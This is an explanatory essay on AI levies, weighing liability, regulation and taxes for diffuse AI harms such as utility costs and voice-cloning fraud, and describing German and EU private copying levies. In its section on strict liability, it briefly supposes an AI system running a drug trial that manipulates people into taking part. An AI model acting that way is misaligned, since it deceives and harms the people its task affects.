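# Blanket levies on AI to pay for harms too diffuse to litigate

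## What a blanket levy is and which AI harms escape the courts

A blanket levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of products or services, owed whether or not the payer has harmed anyone. The money goes into a common fund that pays for some cost the class as a whole causes. Governments have imposed such charges on copying devices, vaccines and pollution for decades. Since 2025, legislators and researchers have proposed similar charges on AI.

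Blanket levies are of interest because courts cannot address some harms. A lawsuit needs a claimant, a defendant, a wrong, and a loss that the wrong caused. Diffuse harm, meaning a loss spread over so many people or causes that no victim can realistically sue an identified party for it, lacks at least one of these elements. A levy can raise money without any of them, which makes it useful but also prompts most of the objections to it.

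*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies tax terms to AI. The base is what the levy falls on, such as a device, a unit of electricity or a company's revenue. The rate is the amount due per unit or per dollar of the base. A charge of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres that use a billion kilowatt-hours a year raises $1 million. Electricity here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the state charges for because it cannot measure the harm directly. The choice of proxy affects how payers behave. Faivre and Cen point out that a charge on the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a charge on the capacity it reserves encourages it to keep its demand steady. A legislature can spend the revenue on anything unless there is an earmark, a legal rule that reserves it for a stated purpose. US law, for example, earmarks fuel taxes for the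 Highway Trust Fund.

A blanket levy resembles several familiar payments. A fine is a penalty for breaking a rule, whereas someone who pays a levy may have broken none. Courts award damages for a wrong to a particular person and base the amount on that person's loss. An insurance premium buys cover for the payer at a price that depends on the payer's own risk. A levy need not buy the payer any protection, and in its simplest form it costs careful companies as much as careless ones. A general tax has a broad base, and its revenue is not reserved for a particular purpose. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares tax systems, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments to the general government", meaning that the payer gets nothing specific in return. Many blanket levies meet that definition and are taxes in law. Others fit the definition less well because they go to a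 private body that represents the people owed money.

### Why the charge reaches harmless uses

AI is what economists call a general purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) compares an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine built around it. The same model can draft a fraudster's script and a tenant's letter to a landlord. If both are 300 words long, they use about the same number of tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to measure and bill usage, so a levy on tokens would charge them about the same.

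How much harmless users pay depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose one use in 10,000 leads to a loss of $500. Full compensation then costs five cents per use, and harmless users pay nearly all of it. One defence is that everybody gains from the cheap, open access that also lets fraudsters in. This defence weakens as the charge grows relative to the value of an ordinary use, because people then give up good uses to avoid it. For example, Faivre and Cen describe how a levy on every form of model training could push small companies towards off-the-shelf models and away from adapting a model to their own field, which is often where the benefit lies.

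A levy with a narrower base would charge fewer parties that cause no harm, but officials would need a way to check what falls within that base. This is partly why a levy that officials can administer has to be broad. Faivre and Cen, for example, ask whether electricity used for ordinary search results counts as AI-related when those results indirectly produce data for training models.

### Four reasons a harm never reaches judgment

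Many AI harms already reach the courts, so the case for a levy has to rest on those that don't. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms of AI use into misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, security threats and psychological harm, and several of these groups have already led to lawsuits. For example, families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. According to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, which is feasible because the victim and the sum are fairly easy to establish.

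**The loss is too small.** Household power bills are the clearest example. PJM Interconnection, which runs the electricity grid for 13 US states and the District of Columbia, holds auctions to secure generating capacity for future demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of four auctions, and that they made up $10.48 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale power price from January to July 2026, as Utility Dive (2026) reported. The R Street Institute's *Anatomy of a Pennsylvania Electricity Bill* (2026) breaks down a September bill of $242.32 for 983 kilowatt-hours. If the wholesale cost reached that customer in full, data centres accounted for about $10 of the bill. Over a year of such bills, that is roughly $124, far less than a lawsuit costs. The estimate covers all data centres, whether or not they run AI,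 and leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices.

A class action lets thousands of people with small losses sue together, but it still needs a defendant who wronged them all. Here many data centres each added some demand, and a lawful auction set the price under rules that federal regulators approved. The losses also spread far beyond the data centres. Sherman (2026), writing for an Illinois consumer group in *Data centers and your electric bills*, warns residents that blocking a local data centre will not shield their bills, because capacity auctions cover whole multi-state regions. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's utility customers, says they are bearing $2 billion of transmission costs with little or no data-centre load in the state to share them. Customers' advocates have therefore gone to the grid operator, PJM, instead of the courts. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM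 urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November 2026 they and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centres from the demand forecast.

**Nobody can identify the injurer.** In a "distress" scam, a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble and asks for money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints of internet crime, records more than $5 million in claimed losses from such scams. That is a small part of the $893 million claimed across 22,364 complaints with some link to AI. The FBI had not published such a total before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The average is about $40,000 per complaint, although large investment frauds raise it. Many of these victims have lost enough to justify a lawsuit but have no one to sue. Cryptocurrency features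 in $659 million of the AI-related losses, and the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia.

Victims would also struggle to sue the company that made the cloning tool, because they seldom know which tool the caller used. Even a known tool may combine the work of several firms. Tran gives the example of a medical chatbot that a Southeast Asian company builds on a free American model. The company that offers the chatbot is a fairly clear defendant, but the responsibility of the model's maker is unsettled. The FBI's totals are also uncertain, since they rest on what complainants reported, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved.

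**For some harms, causation can be shown only across a population.** Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people in every 1,000 develop depression in a given year, but 13 in every 1,000 heavy users of some chatbot do. A good enough study could establish that the chatbot caused three of the 13 cases, but nobody could tell which three. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused this claimant's injury. For each of the 13 the probability is 3/13, or 23 per cent, so all of them lose, including the three whom the chatbot harmed. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the chance that it caused a given case is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. Above that point, claimants can win even though they would have fallen ill anyway.

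Harm is harder to prove in real cases than the arithmetic suggests. Curl and Rozenshtein note that many things affect mental health at once, and that the companies under suspicion often hold the only data on how people used their products. Harm from eroded trust in information is even harder to prove. Convincing fakes make it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fabricated, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". Surveys might detect a fall in trust across a country, but no citizen could show which fake caused their own doubts, or how those doubts had harmed them.

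**Some harms violate no legal right.** A news site loses readers when an AI system answers the questions that once brought them there. The loss may be large, the AI company is known, and the site's traffic records may point to the cause. But a publisher has no right to keep its readers, and a rival who wins them by lawful competition owes it nothing. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a suit over copying may fail if the AI's summary restates the facts in new words. A worker whose employer lawfully replaces them with software is in much the same position.

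Legislatures can make some of these harms possible to litigate by creating new rights. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook. Each person's loss was slight and hard to price, but Illinois had a statute that gave its residents rights over their biometric data. Curl and Rozenshtein recount that a suit under that law and the privacy laws of other states ended in a $50 million settlement. When a harm escapes the courts because the victims lack a legal right, creating that right is an alternative to a levy. A new right does much less for someone who received a voice-cloned call from an untraceable number.

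### Three jobs for one charge

A successful lawsuit compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives other companies a reason to take care. A levy separates these effects, and its designer has to decide which to pursue. Faivre and Cen distinguish the aims of correcting harmful activity, redistributing costs and gains, and funding regulation. For harms that escape the courts, these correspond to reducing the harm, compensating victims, and raising money for oversight or public goods.

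Compensation requires enough revenue and some way to identify victims. What the levy is charged on hardly matters, as long as it raises enough. For example, a charge on AI subscriptions could repay people who lost their savings to voice-cloning scams.

A levy meant to reduce harm needs a base that shrinks when the payer behaves more safely, and a rate close to the harm done by each additional unit of that base. It can reduce harm even if the victims receive none of the money. The argument for it rests on externalities, which are costs that an activity puts on other people and that its price leaves out, such as the smoke from a factory. Many economists would exclude the publisher's lost readers, and any part of a power bill increase that comes only from higher demand, because another party gains what the bystander loses. Faivre and Cen treat the higher power bills as an externality. They say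 that replacing workers is not an externality in itself, though its wider effects may be. The dispute matters because there can be a good case for helping people who have lost out even when the case for discouraging the activity that caused their loss is weak.

Oversight needs a steady income, but usually a much smaller one than compensation does. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress allotted up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models. That is about one ninetieth of the AI-related losses reported in complaints to the FBI. Spending on public goods could also address harms like eroded trust. A fund has no obvious person to pay for such a harm, but it could finance tools that verify recordings.

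A levy can compensate victims fully while doing little to prevent the harm, as an invented example shows. Two companies each sell 50 million minutes of synthetic speech a year. Company A confirms that a speaker has agreed before it copies a voice, and company B does not. Fraudsters use B's product to take $2,000 from each of 1,000 households. The government charges both companies two cents a minute, collects $2 million, and repays every household (leaving aside the cost of running the fund). The levy does almost nothing to reduce the fraud. A consent check would cost B $300,000 a year and stop nine frauds in ten, but B would owe the same $1 million with or without it. The fraudster pays perhaps six cents more for a three-minute call that brings in $2,000.

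If the government charges four cents a minute, and only on speech from companies without a consent check, Company B faces a bill of $2 million, so it installs the check and owes nothing. Losses fall to $200,000. But the fund is now empty, so it can't pay the 100 households that fraudsters still reach, or an inspector to find out whether B's check works.

Existing levies are of three kinds. Many countries, especially in Europe, charge for copying devices and blank media, and pay the proceeds to authors and performers for private copies that nobody could trace. The United States collects a small charge on each dose of many common vaccines, and uses the money to pay people with recognised injuries without asking them to prove fault. Pollution charges, such as a carbon tax, make polluters pay for each unit they emit, to give them a reason to emit less.

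## Deciding whether a levy fits the harm

A legislature could respond to a harm that escapes the courts with a levy, but it could also make it easier to sue, ban the dangerous practice, or use ordinary taxes and benefits to help the people who lose out. The legal economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between lawsuits and safety rules on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. His later work applies much the same conditions to corrective taxes, which are set close to the harm done by one more unit of an activity.

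### Four conditions, extended to levies

Strict liability makes an injurer pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so a court needs to measure only harm that has already happened. A regulator needs to know much more, including what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that a corrective tax falls between the two. The state can ignore the cost of precautions, but it has to estimate the harm in advance.

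That estimate causes problems when payers do different amounts of harm. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) models a state that cannot tell which injurers do more harm per unit of activity, so the best it can do is charge them all the average. Suppose one chatbot causes one cent of harm per conversation and another, otherwise identical, causes nine. A levy of five cents per conversation discourages use of the safer chatbot too much and use of the more dangerous one too little.

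A levy works better than a lawsuit when a firm couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of damage. If the damage happens, the firm can pay only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. But it could easily afford a tax equal to the expected harm, which is $10,000.

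A levy also works when victims don't sue. If only one harm in five leads to a successful suit, an injurer expects to pay 20 cents for each dollar of damage. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up the difference, but Shavell points out that the injurer may not have the money.

The cost of running each system is harder to compare. Courts spend nothing until someone suffers harm, so liability is cheap when accidents are rare. A tax collected at the point of sale can also be cheap, but Shavell's corrective tax compensates nobody. A levy that pays victims needs staff to check their claims, which adds back some of the cost of a court. Compensation may also make people less careful, since a family that expects a fund to repay its losses has less reason to agree on a password for verifying emergency phone calls.

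Shavell (2010) concludes that the state should keep liability in full and tax only the harm that liability misses. If injurers are all alike, the best tax per unit of activity is

*t* = (1 − *p*) × *h*,

where *p* is the chance that a victim sues and *h* is the expected harm per unit, after the precautions that the threat of lawsuits has already prompted.

Company B, the invented voice company from the previous section, shows how much depends on *p*. A $300,000 consent check would prevent $1.8 million of the $2 million that fraudsters take through its product each year. Suppose the law made the company liable, but victims recovered only one dollar in ten. The check would save the company only $180,000 in liability, so it wouldn't install it. The levy would then have to cover $1.8 million, or 3.6 cents on each of the company's 50 million minutes of speech. If victims recovered one dollar in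 five, the check would save the company $360,000, so it would install it. Losses would fall to $200,000, of which lawsuits would cover $40,000 and a levy of about a third of a cent a minute would cover the rest. Making it slightly easier to sue can therefore reduce losses more than a large levy can.

Shavell suggests that taxes suit pollution of the air or large bodies of water, because a given amount of a pollutant does similar harm whoever releases it and victims struggle to trace its source. Liability suits most accidents, because some injurers are much more dangerous than others and many could take precautions that a tax would not reward. Victims of AI, like victims of pollution, often cannot trace the injurer, but AI products vary in danger at least as much as cranes or oil tankers do. A levy on AI as a whole would therefore be a crude way to reduce harm, even where it was a good way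 to raise money.

### What the alternatives can and cannot reach

The main proposal for strengthening liability is to make it strict. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that courts should treat developing the most capable AI systems like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and it usually interprets that question narrowly. After a car crash, it considers whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil thinks a developer that ran the standard safety tests would probably escape liability for a huge scam run on its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

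Shavell's models support Weil on this point. A company that is liable only for negligence pays nothing once it has taken enough care, so liability gives it no reason to do less of a risky activity. Under strict liability it also pays for the harm that remains. Weil argues that this would slow innovation only when the expected damage began to rival the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down.

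Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Weil proposes punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's loss, for small harms that could easily have been catastrophes. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. A court would make the company compensate the injured participants and also pay for the larger risk that the episode revealed. This approach depends on there being enough near misses. If there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, Weil reckons, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, punitive damages would probably not be enough.

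Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims still have to identify who harmed them. It does not help a family that cannot tell which tool a fraudster used to clone a voice. Weil also accepts that nobody could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation. Liability also would not lead companies to do enough safety research, because much of the benefit goes to others.

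Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify who caused an injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered DES, a drug that many companies had made to the same formula and sold for use in pregnancy. Women who blamed the drug for their tumours could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. Over many cases, a company's payments should come close to the harm its own pills had done.

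This approach, known as market-share liability, resembles a levy that a court imposes after the event, although claimants still have to prove that the product injured them. It would work badly for voice cloning. DES pills were interchangeable, so each maker's sales were a fair guide to the harm it caused. In the invented example, the two voice companies had equal sales, but fraudsters used only the company without a consent check. Market-share liability would not help heavy chatbot users with depression, because they cannot show that any chatbot caused their illness.

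Class actions overcome a different obstacle, the cost of suing over a small loss, and they can raise a lot of money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm* cites the AI company Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over pirated books, and the Clearview settlement over facial recognition, which gave the people it covered a 23 per cent stake in the company. In both cases the claimants could point to a legal right and a company that had allegedly violated it. Shavell warns that even then, measuring each victim's loss can cost more than the alternatives if the harm is continuous and affects millions of people.

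Direct regulation can prevent harm that no payment would repair. Requiring consent checks would stop nine in ten of the frauds in the invented example, without anyone metering speech or running a fund. But regulators have to know which precautions work, and Weil doubts that anyone knows this for the most capable AI systems, whose safety is an unsolved research problem. The rule also wouldn't compensate the 100 households that fraudsters would still reach. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using lawsuits and safety rules together is generally better than relying on either alone.

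A levy can support regulation by paying for inspectors, and in the United States it may be easier to enact. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax measures through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. Most other legislation needs a larger majority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

For some losses, especially unemployment, the strongest alternative is the ordinary tax and benefit system. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that taking more from people as they earn more gives them less reason to work, whether the government does it through income tax or a legal rule, but that a legal rule also distorts the activity it governs. By the same logic, a levy to help displaced workers would discourage useful applications of AI, which an income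 tax would not do directly. People who lose their jobs can also claim general benefits without proving that AI was the cause.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns redistribution between richer and poorer people, so it does not count against a charge designed to reduce a harm. Benefits based on income also do not help a middle-income family that has lost its savings to a scam that used a cloned voice. Revenue is another problem because, as Faivre and Cen note, if AI replaced many workers, governments would collect less in payroll taxes just as more people needed support. Governments would then have to tax something else, such as profits, consumption, or the computing power and tokens that AI uses.

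Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares. Fast-growing technology companies often owe little income tax because they make losses, but they can still issue stock without needing cash. The public would gain a vote in company decisions as well as a share of the profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that diluting existing owners would reduce investment in AI, and they expect owners to challenge the tax as an unconstitutional taking of property.

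Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on these lines, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June 2026. Bearer-Friend and Polcz support it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They say it would put half the ownership of the largest AI companies, worth an estimated $7 trillion, into a public fund with seats on the companies' boards. President Trump and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have said the administration is working on a voluntary alternative, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that to give the public little or no say.

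Such a fund would be large but poorly targeted at victims. If it paid out 3 per cent of $7 trillion each year, every US resident would get about $600. A household that had lost $40,000 to fraud would receive no more than its neighbours. The government would also have a financial interest in AI companies' share prices, which might make it reluctant to impose rules or damages that lowered them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the opposite, that public board members would block harmful decisions. Either outcome seems possible, depending heavily on who ran the fund.

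### Testing eight harms

Faivre and Cen list eight harms that AI may impose on outsiders and explain why each is hard to measure. In the table below, the answers on measurement come mainly from their account, and the other answers are judgements. A "no" in one column need not rule out a levy, because the requirements depend on what the levy is for. For example, a compensation fund only works if its victims can be identified, whereas a corrective tax has to vary with the amount of harm.

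| Harm | Can officials measure it? | Can they identify victims? | Does a chargeable activity track it? | Is money a fit remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity and water costs | Mostly, though AI's share is hard to separate | Yes, from utility accounts | Fairly well: electricity, water or reserved capacity | Yes |
| Lost jobs and lower wages | Partly; other changes also affect jobs | The unemployed, yes; those displaced by AI, seldom | Poorly; the same tool may assist or replace a worker | For lost income, yes |
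| Emissions, resource use and electronic waste | Partly; the damage varies by place and energy source | Rarely; many are not yet born | Fairly well, if the charge is on the emissions or waste | For clean-up, but not for irreversible damage |
| Misinformation and AI errors | Poorly | Rarely | Poorly | For checking facts, but not for lost trust |
| Bias and discrimination | Sometimes across a group, seldom for one person | Sometimes, after an audit | No | Only in part |
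| Loss of privacy | Poorly, until someone leaks or misuses the data | Sometimes, after a breach | Poorly | Only in part |
| Cyberattacks and malicious automation | After an attack, often | Usually | Poorly; harmful and harmless use look alike | For financial losses, yes |
| Catastrophic risk | No; estimates are speculative | Not in advance | Poorly; model size is a rough guide | For prevention only |

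A real harm may still be a poor candidate for an AI levy if broader policies can address it, as with job losses and emissions. General welfare benefits can support displaced workers without a test of what caused each redundancy. A carbon tax applies to emissions whether they come from a data centre or a cement works. Faivre and Cen warn that an AI tax could charge companies twice for environmental damage that other taxes already cover.

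Psychological harm from chatbots is not among the eight, and a fund would struggle as much as a court to tell which users a chatbot had harmed. Time spent with a chatbot is easy to measure, but an hour's use may be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. There is a case for a levy if good studies establish that chatbots cause illness, because the money could pay for treatment.

### Should anyone put a price on privacy or discrimination?

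Faivre and Cen think privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates for taxation, partly because they are hard to measure. Taxing rights violations also suggests that some violations are acceptable, and companies can weigh the tax against expected profits. In other cases, they argue, the victim's loss so far exceeds any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it.

The worry about acceptable violations is persuasive if a levy replaces a prohibition. It is weaker if the prohibition stays in place, because paying the levy then doesn't make a violation lawful. Courts already award money for both kinds of wrong without making them lawful. But a court that awards damages for discrimination has found that a particular company broke the law, and it can often order the company to stop. A levy involves no such finding, since careful companies owe it too. Someone whom a hiring system rejected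 because of their race may care more about the finding than the money.

The argument that money would trivialise the loss is weaker, because it applies equally to death and disability, for which courts routinely award damages. For losses that no purchase can replace, Shavell (2005) separates what the injurer should pay from what the victim should receive. The injurer should face the full loss, or it will take too little care. The victim may have a financial need for only part of that sum, in which case the state could collect the rest as a fine. The limits of money are a good reason not to claim that a fund has made victims whole, but they don't justify charging the company less.

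A more practical objection is that discrimination doesn't track anything a tax authority can easily count. Two lenders whose systems each screen a million applicants would owe the same amount, even if one system treated applicants fairly and the other didn't. Faivre and Cen consider reducing taxes for companies whose systems score well on fairness or privacy benchmarks. That would distinguish better systems from worse ones, but it would also put a price on harms they are reluctant to price. They also warn that companies might do well on the benchmarks while changing little else. Audits and lawsuits are better ways to find out which company's system is unfair.

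A levy fits some privacy harms better than others. If criminals use leaked data to empty a bank account, the victim has an ordinary financial loss that a fund could repay. People who have only lost control of their data need a way to regain it, such as a right to make companies delete the data.

### Where a levy remains a candidate

A levy best fits financial losses that victims can prove but cannot trace to anyone they could sue. Examples include savings lost to AI-assisted fraud and the costs of some cyberattacks. A broad levy would do little to prevent these losses, so safety rules would still be necessary, as would lawsuits against any company that victims could identify.

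Higher utility bills are easier to measure and link to a taxable activity, but regulators can often deal with them more directly than through a levy. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This reduces the risk that other customers will pay for power lines and plants that data centres asked for and then did not need. A levy could be more useful where the costs cross state borders, as they do for Maryland's utility customers.

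A levy might also suit illnesses that researchers can link to a product across a population but not in an individual patient. It could pay for treatment without each patient having to prove the cause. Policymakers would need strong evidence that the product causes the illness, since otherwise its users would be paying for a problem that neither they nor its makers had created.

For misinformation and catastrophic risk, a levy could pay for prevention, such as tools that verify recordings or the safety research that Weil expects companies to neglect. The government could start from the cost of this work when deciding how much to raise, so it would not have to put a value on lost trust or estimate the odds of a disaster.

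## Charging the device: how private copying levies work

A levy suits the losses from home copying of music because they are financial but nobody can trace them to a particular copier. Since 1965, governments have used private copying levies on devices and blank media to pay rightholders. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) counts 51 countries with such a system. CISAC is the international federation of authors' collecting societies, which collect copyright payments and distribute them to rightholders, so its members have a stake in the levies.

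### Why Germany charged the tape recorder

Tape recorders went on sale to German consumers in the early 1950s. Bernt Hugenholtz, a professor of copyright law, describes what followed in a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). GEMA, a music collecting society, wanted every owner to buy a licence, which cost 10 marks a year and later 12. Critics replied that people could also infringe copyright with a piano, yet nobody needed a licence to own one. They also pointed out that the copyright act of 1901 let people make copies for personal use.

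GEMA sued Grundig and three other manufacturers, and in 1955 the Federal Court of Justice largely agreed with it. The judges reasoned that legislators in 1901 could not have imagined near-perfect copies at home and had mainly wanted to help poor musicians who copied sheet music by hand. They therefore held that taping protected music at home infringed copyright. But the court required Grundig only to warn its customers, which made little difference. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million recorders, and about 5,000 owners, or one in 600, had a licence.

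GEMA then asked for an order requiring manufacturers to find out who was buying the machines. The court refused in 1964, mainly because of the constitutional protection of the home. Buyers' names would not have helped much anyway, since some people used their recorders for dictation or birdsong, and others resold them. The judges suggested that GEMA could instead ask manufacturers for a single payment on each machine. Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, had voluntarily agreed to such a payment in the early 1950s, at 1 per cent of production value.

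Parliament adopted the idea in the Copyright Act of 1965. The Act made it legal to tape music at home and required manufacturers and importers to pay a collecting society up to 5 per cent of the factory price of each recorder. The parliamentary committee knew that some buyers only wanted to record dictation, but it thought nearly every recorder would be used to tape music at some point. The levy raised about 4 million marks in its first year and, Hugenholtz reports, six times as much by 1978.

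The Act was a bargain in which buyers gained a legal right to the private copying they were already doing, and composers received money for a right they had failed to enforce. A levy for the victims of voice-cloning fraud could not offer its payers similar legal permission, because no legislature would legalize the fraud.

### Following the money from one phone

A 2001 directive allows EU countries to permit private copying if rightholders receive "fair compensation". *The Levy Runs Dry* (Poort and Quintais, 2013) explains that the person who makes the copy should in principle pay. But people who make private copies are hard to identify and each copy does very little harm, so EU law lets governments charge the businesses that supply the equipment.

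In Germany, phone importers pay the levy to ZPÜ, a joint agency of the collecting societies. *Mobiltelefone*, ZPÜ's guide for importers, lists a tariff of €6.25 for a consumer's phone and €3.125 for a business phone. Importers that join an agreement between ZPÜ and their trade association get a 20 per cent discount. The levy applies only to phones with a media player, so a phone that can play only ringtones is exempt.

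Suppose an importer that has joined the agreement sells 160,000 phones to consumers and 40,000 to businesses between January and June. It must report these sales by 15 August. ZPÜ then bills it €5 for each consumer phone and €2.50 for each business phone, a total of €900,000. The importer has until 31 October to pay. An importer outside the agreement would owe €1,125,000 for the same sales. If it refuses to pay, the dispute can go to an arbitration board at the German patent office, which published one such case as DPMA (2023).

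ZPÜ shares the money among societies that represent different groups. According to *Private Copying and Fair Compensation* (Kretschmer, 2011), a comparison of European levies for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, GEMA then received 42 per cent of the German levies for audio copying, performers and record producers another 42 per cent, and societies for text and images the rest. Each society divides its share among its members. The copyright scholar von Lewinski writes in *Stakeholder Consultation on Copyright Levies in a Converging World* (2006) that societies use samples to estimate how often people copy each work. Nobody knows what the owner of a particular phone copied, so the €5 does not go to the people who wrote the songs on it.

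Other countries charge more for a phone. The French levy is as much as €14, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024), which argues for the technology industry's position. In 2025, Portugal charged 12 cents per gigabyte of memory, up to €15, so any phone with at least 125 gigabytes incurred the maximum.

Levies raised €1.06 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying*, a summary by OPI, the Greek copyright office. The two sides give very different figures for the cost to consumers. DIGITALEUROPE puts the levies on all the devices in a well-equipped four-person home at €147.60 in Germany and €32.80 in the Netherlands. CISAC gives a median of €3.19 per person per year for a similar household. Much of the gap arises because DIGITALEUROPE's totals cover everything the household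 owns rather than one year's cost. If the devices last five years, the German figure is €7.38 per person per year, which is more than twice CISAC's median but not a heavy burden.

### What the rate is supposed to measure

Von Lewinski argues that the levy pays for use, so authors should earn something from every important use of their work, even if it doesn't reduce their sales. On this view, the rate should depend on how often people copy and what the works are worth. In *Padawan* (2010), however, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that compensation must be based on the harm authors suffer when the law permits private copying (Poort 2013, *Copyright levies*).

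Surveys can measure use fairly well. A Munich judgment in the Bavarian legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), mentions surveys of external hard drives in 2016 and smartwatches in 2018. The collecting societies later agreed with a trade association on a tariff of €4.44 per external drive. In another judgment in Gesetze Bayern, the court held that a seller owed €1.50 for each smartwatch.

Estimating harm is much more difficult. One way to do it is

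levy per device = copies per device × share of copies that replace a purchase × income lost per replaced purchase.

Kretschmer cites a Canadian survey from 2006 and 2007, in which the average portable music player held 497 tracks, of which 96 per cent, or about 477, were copies. Suppose rightholders lose 50 cents whenever a copy replaces a purchase. The levy should then be €4.77 if one copy in 50 replaces a purchase and €23.85 if one in ten does. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how much copying reduces sales, and some copies lead people to buy more music.

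Sellers may also have charged for the copying already. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that people will pay more for a recording if they can copy it. Suppose a record company sells an album to 100 people at €10. If it allows copying, ten people copy a friend's album instead of buying it, but the other 90 are willing to pay €12. Revenue rises from €1,000 to €1,080, so a levy would compensate the company for a loss it has not suffered. If 30 people stopped buying, revenue would fall to €840, and the company would have a loss of €160 to compensate.

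The British government relied on this argument in 2014, when it legalised some private copying without a levy. Musicians' organisations challenged the decision. In 2015 the High Court quashed the new rule because the government's evidence did not show that the remaining harm was trivial, though the argument may well have been right.

Kretschmer found that levies varied widely between countries, concluded that harm did not explain the variation, and called the system "deeply irrational". Among the countries that charged a levy, the amount ranged from €0.72 to €56 on the same HP printer and from €1.42 to €19.40 on the same iPod. Annual revenue per head ranged from €0.02 in Romania to €2.60 in France. Differences in income and copying habits can hardly explain a nearly eightyfold gap for one printer. Those figures are old, but DIGITALEUROPE's more recent household totals still differ by a factor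 of more than four between Germany and the Netherlands.

Kretschmer also examined who bears the cost of the levies once prices have adjusted. Across 20 countries, the combined level of levy and sales tax correlated weakly with the price of the HP printer (0.29) and strongly with the price of the iPod (0.84). This suggests that printer makers, who faced more competition, absorbed much of the cost, while Apple passed it on. The method cannot separate the levy from the sales tax, so it is only a rough guide. Still, it casts doubt on the German courts' assumption that buyers ultimately pay. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on that assumption in 1971 when it rejected a claim by the manufacturer Uher that the levy was unequal treatment.

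The levy gives nobody a reason to copy less, whoever pays it, because the importer owes the same €5 even if the phone never holds any copied music. That is acceptable for home copying because the law permits it.

### Which buyers can a government charge?

Padawan, a Spanish company that sold blank discs and music players, refused to pay the levy on them. The Court of Justice ruled that a country could not apply its levy indiscriminately to equipment that businesses and public bodies buy for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying. But a government may presume, without proof, that ordinary consumers use a device's copying functions.

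This exemption for business buyers is hard to apply because an importer that sells through wholesalers often does not know who the final buyer will be. Germany has responded with a half-price tariff for business phones. Importers can prove each business sale or let ZPÜ estimate the number from market research on each brand. In Austria, the importer has to prove business use. A 2025 report on the Austrian justice ministry's website (justiz.gv.at) records the objection that this requirement is questionable under EU law and the reply that nothing else would be workable.

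Courts have mostly accepted that sellers bear this burden of proof. In 2023, the Munich court presumed that people would make private copies even on devices supplied to businesses, unless the seller showed otherwise (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). The Court of Justice ruled similarly in January 2026, according to Law360's *CJEU sets conditions for private-copying levies on device retailers* (2026). Countries may charge retailers for storage media sold to commercial customers, as long as the retailer can avoid the levy by proving that nobody will use the media for private copying. A levy on AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since businesses account for much of AI use and many of them do nothing connected with the harm.

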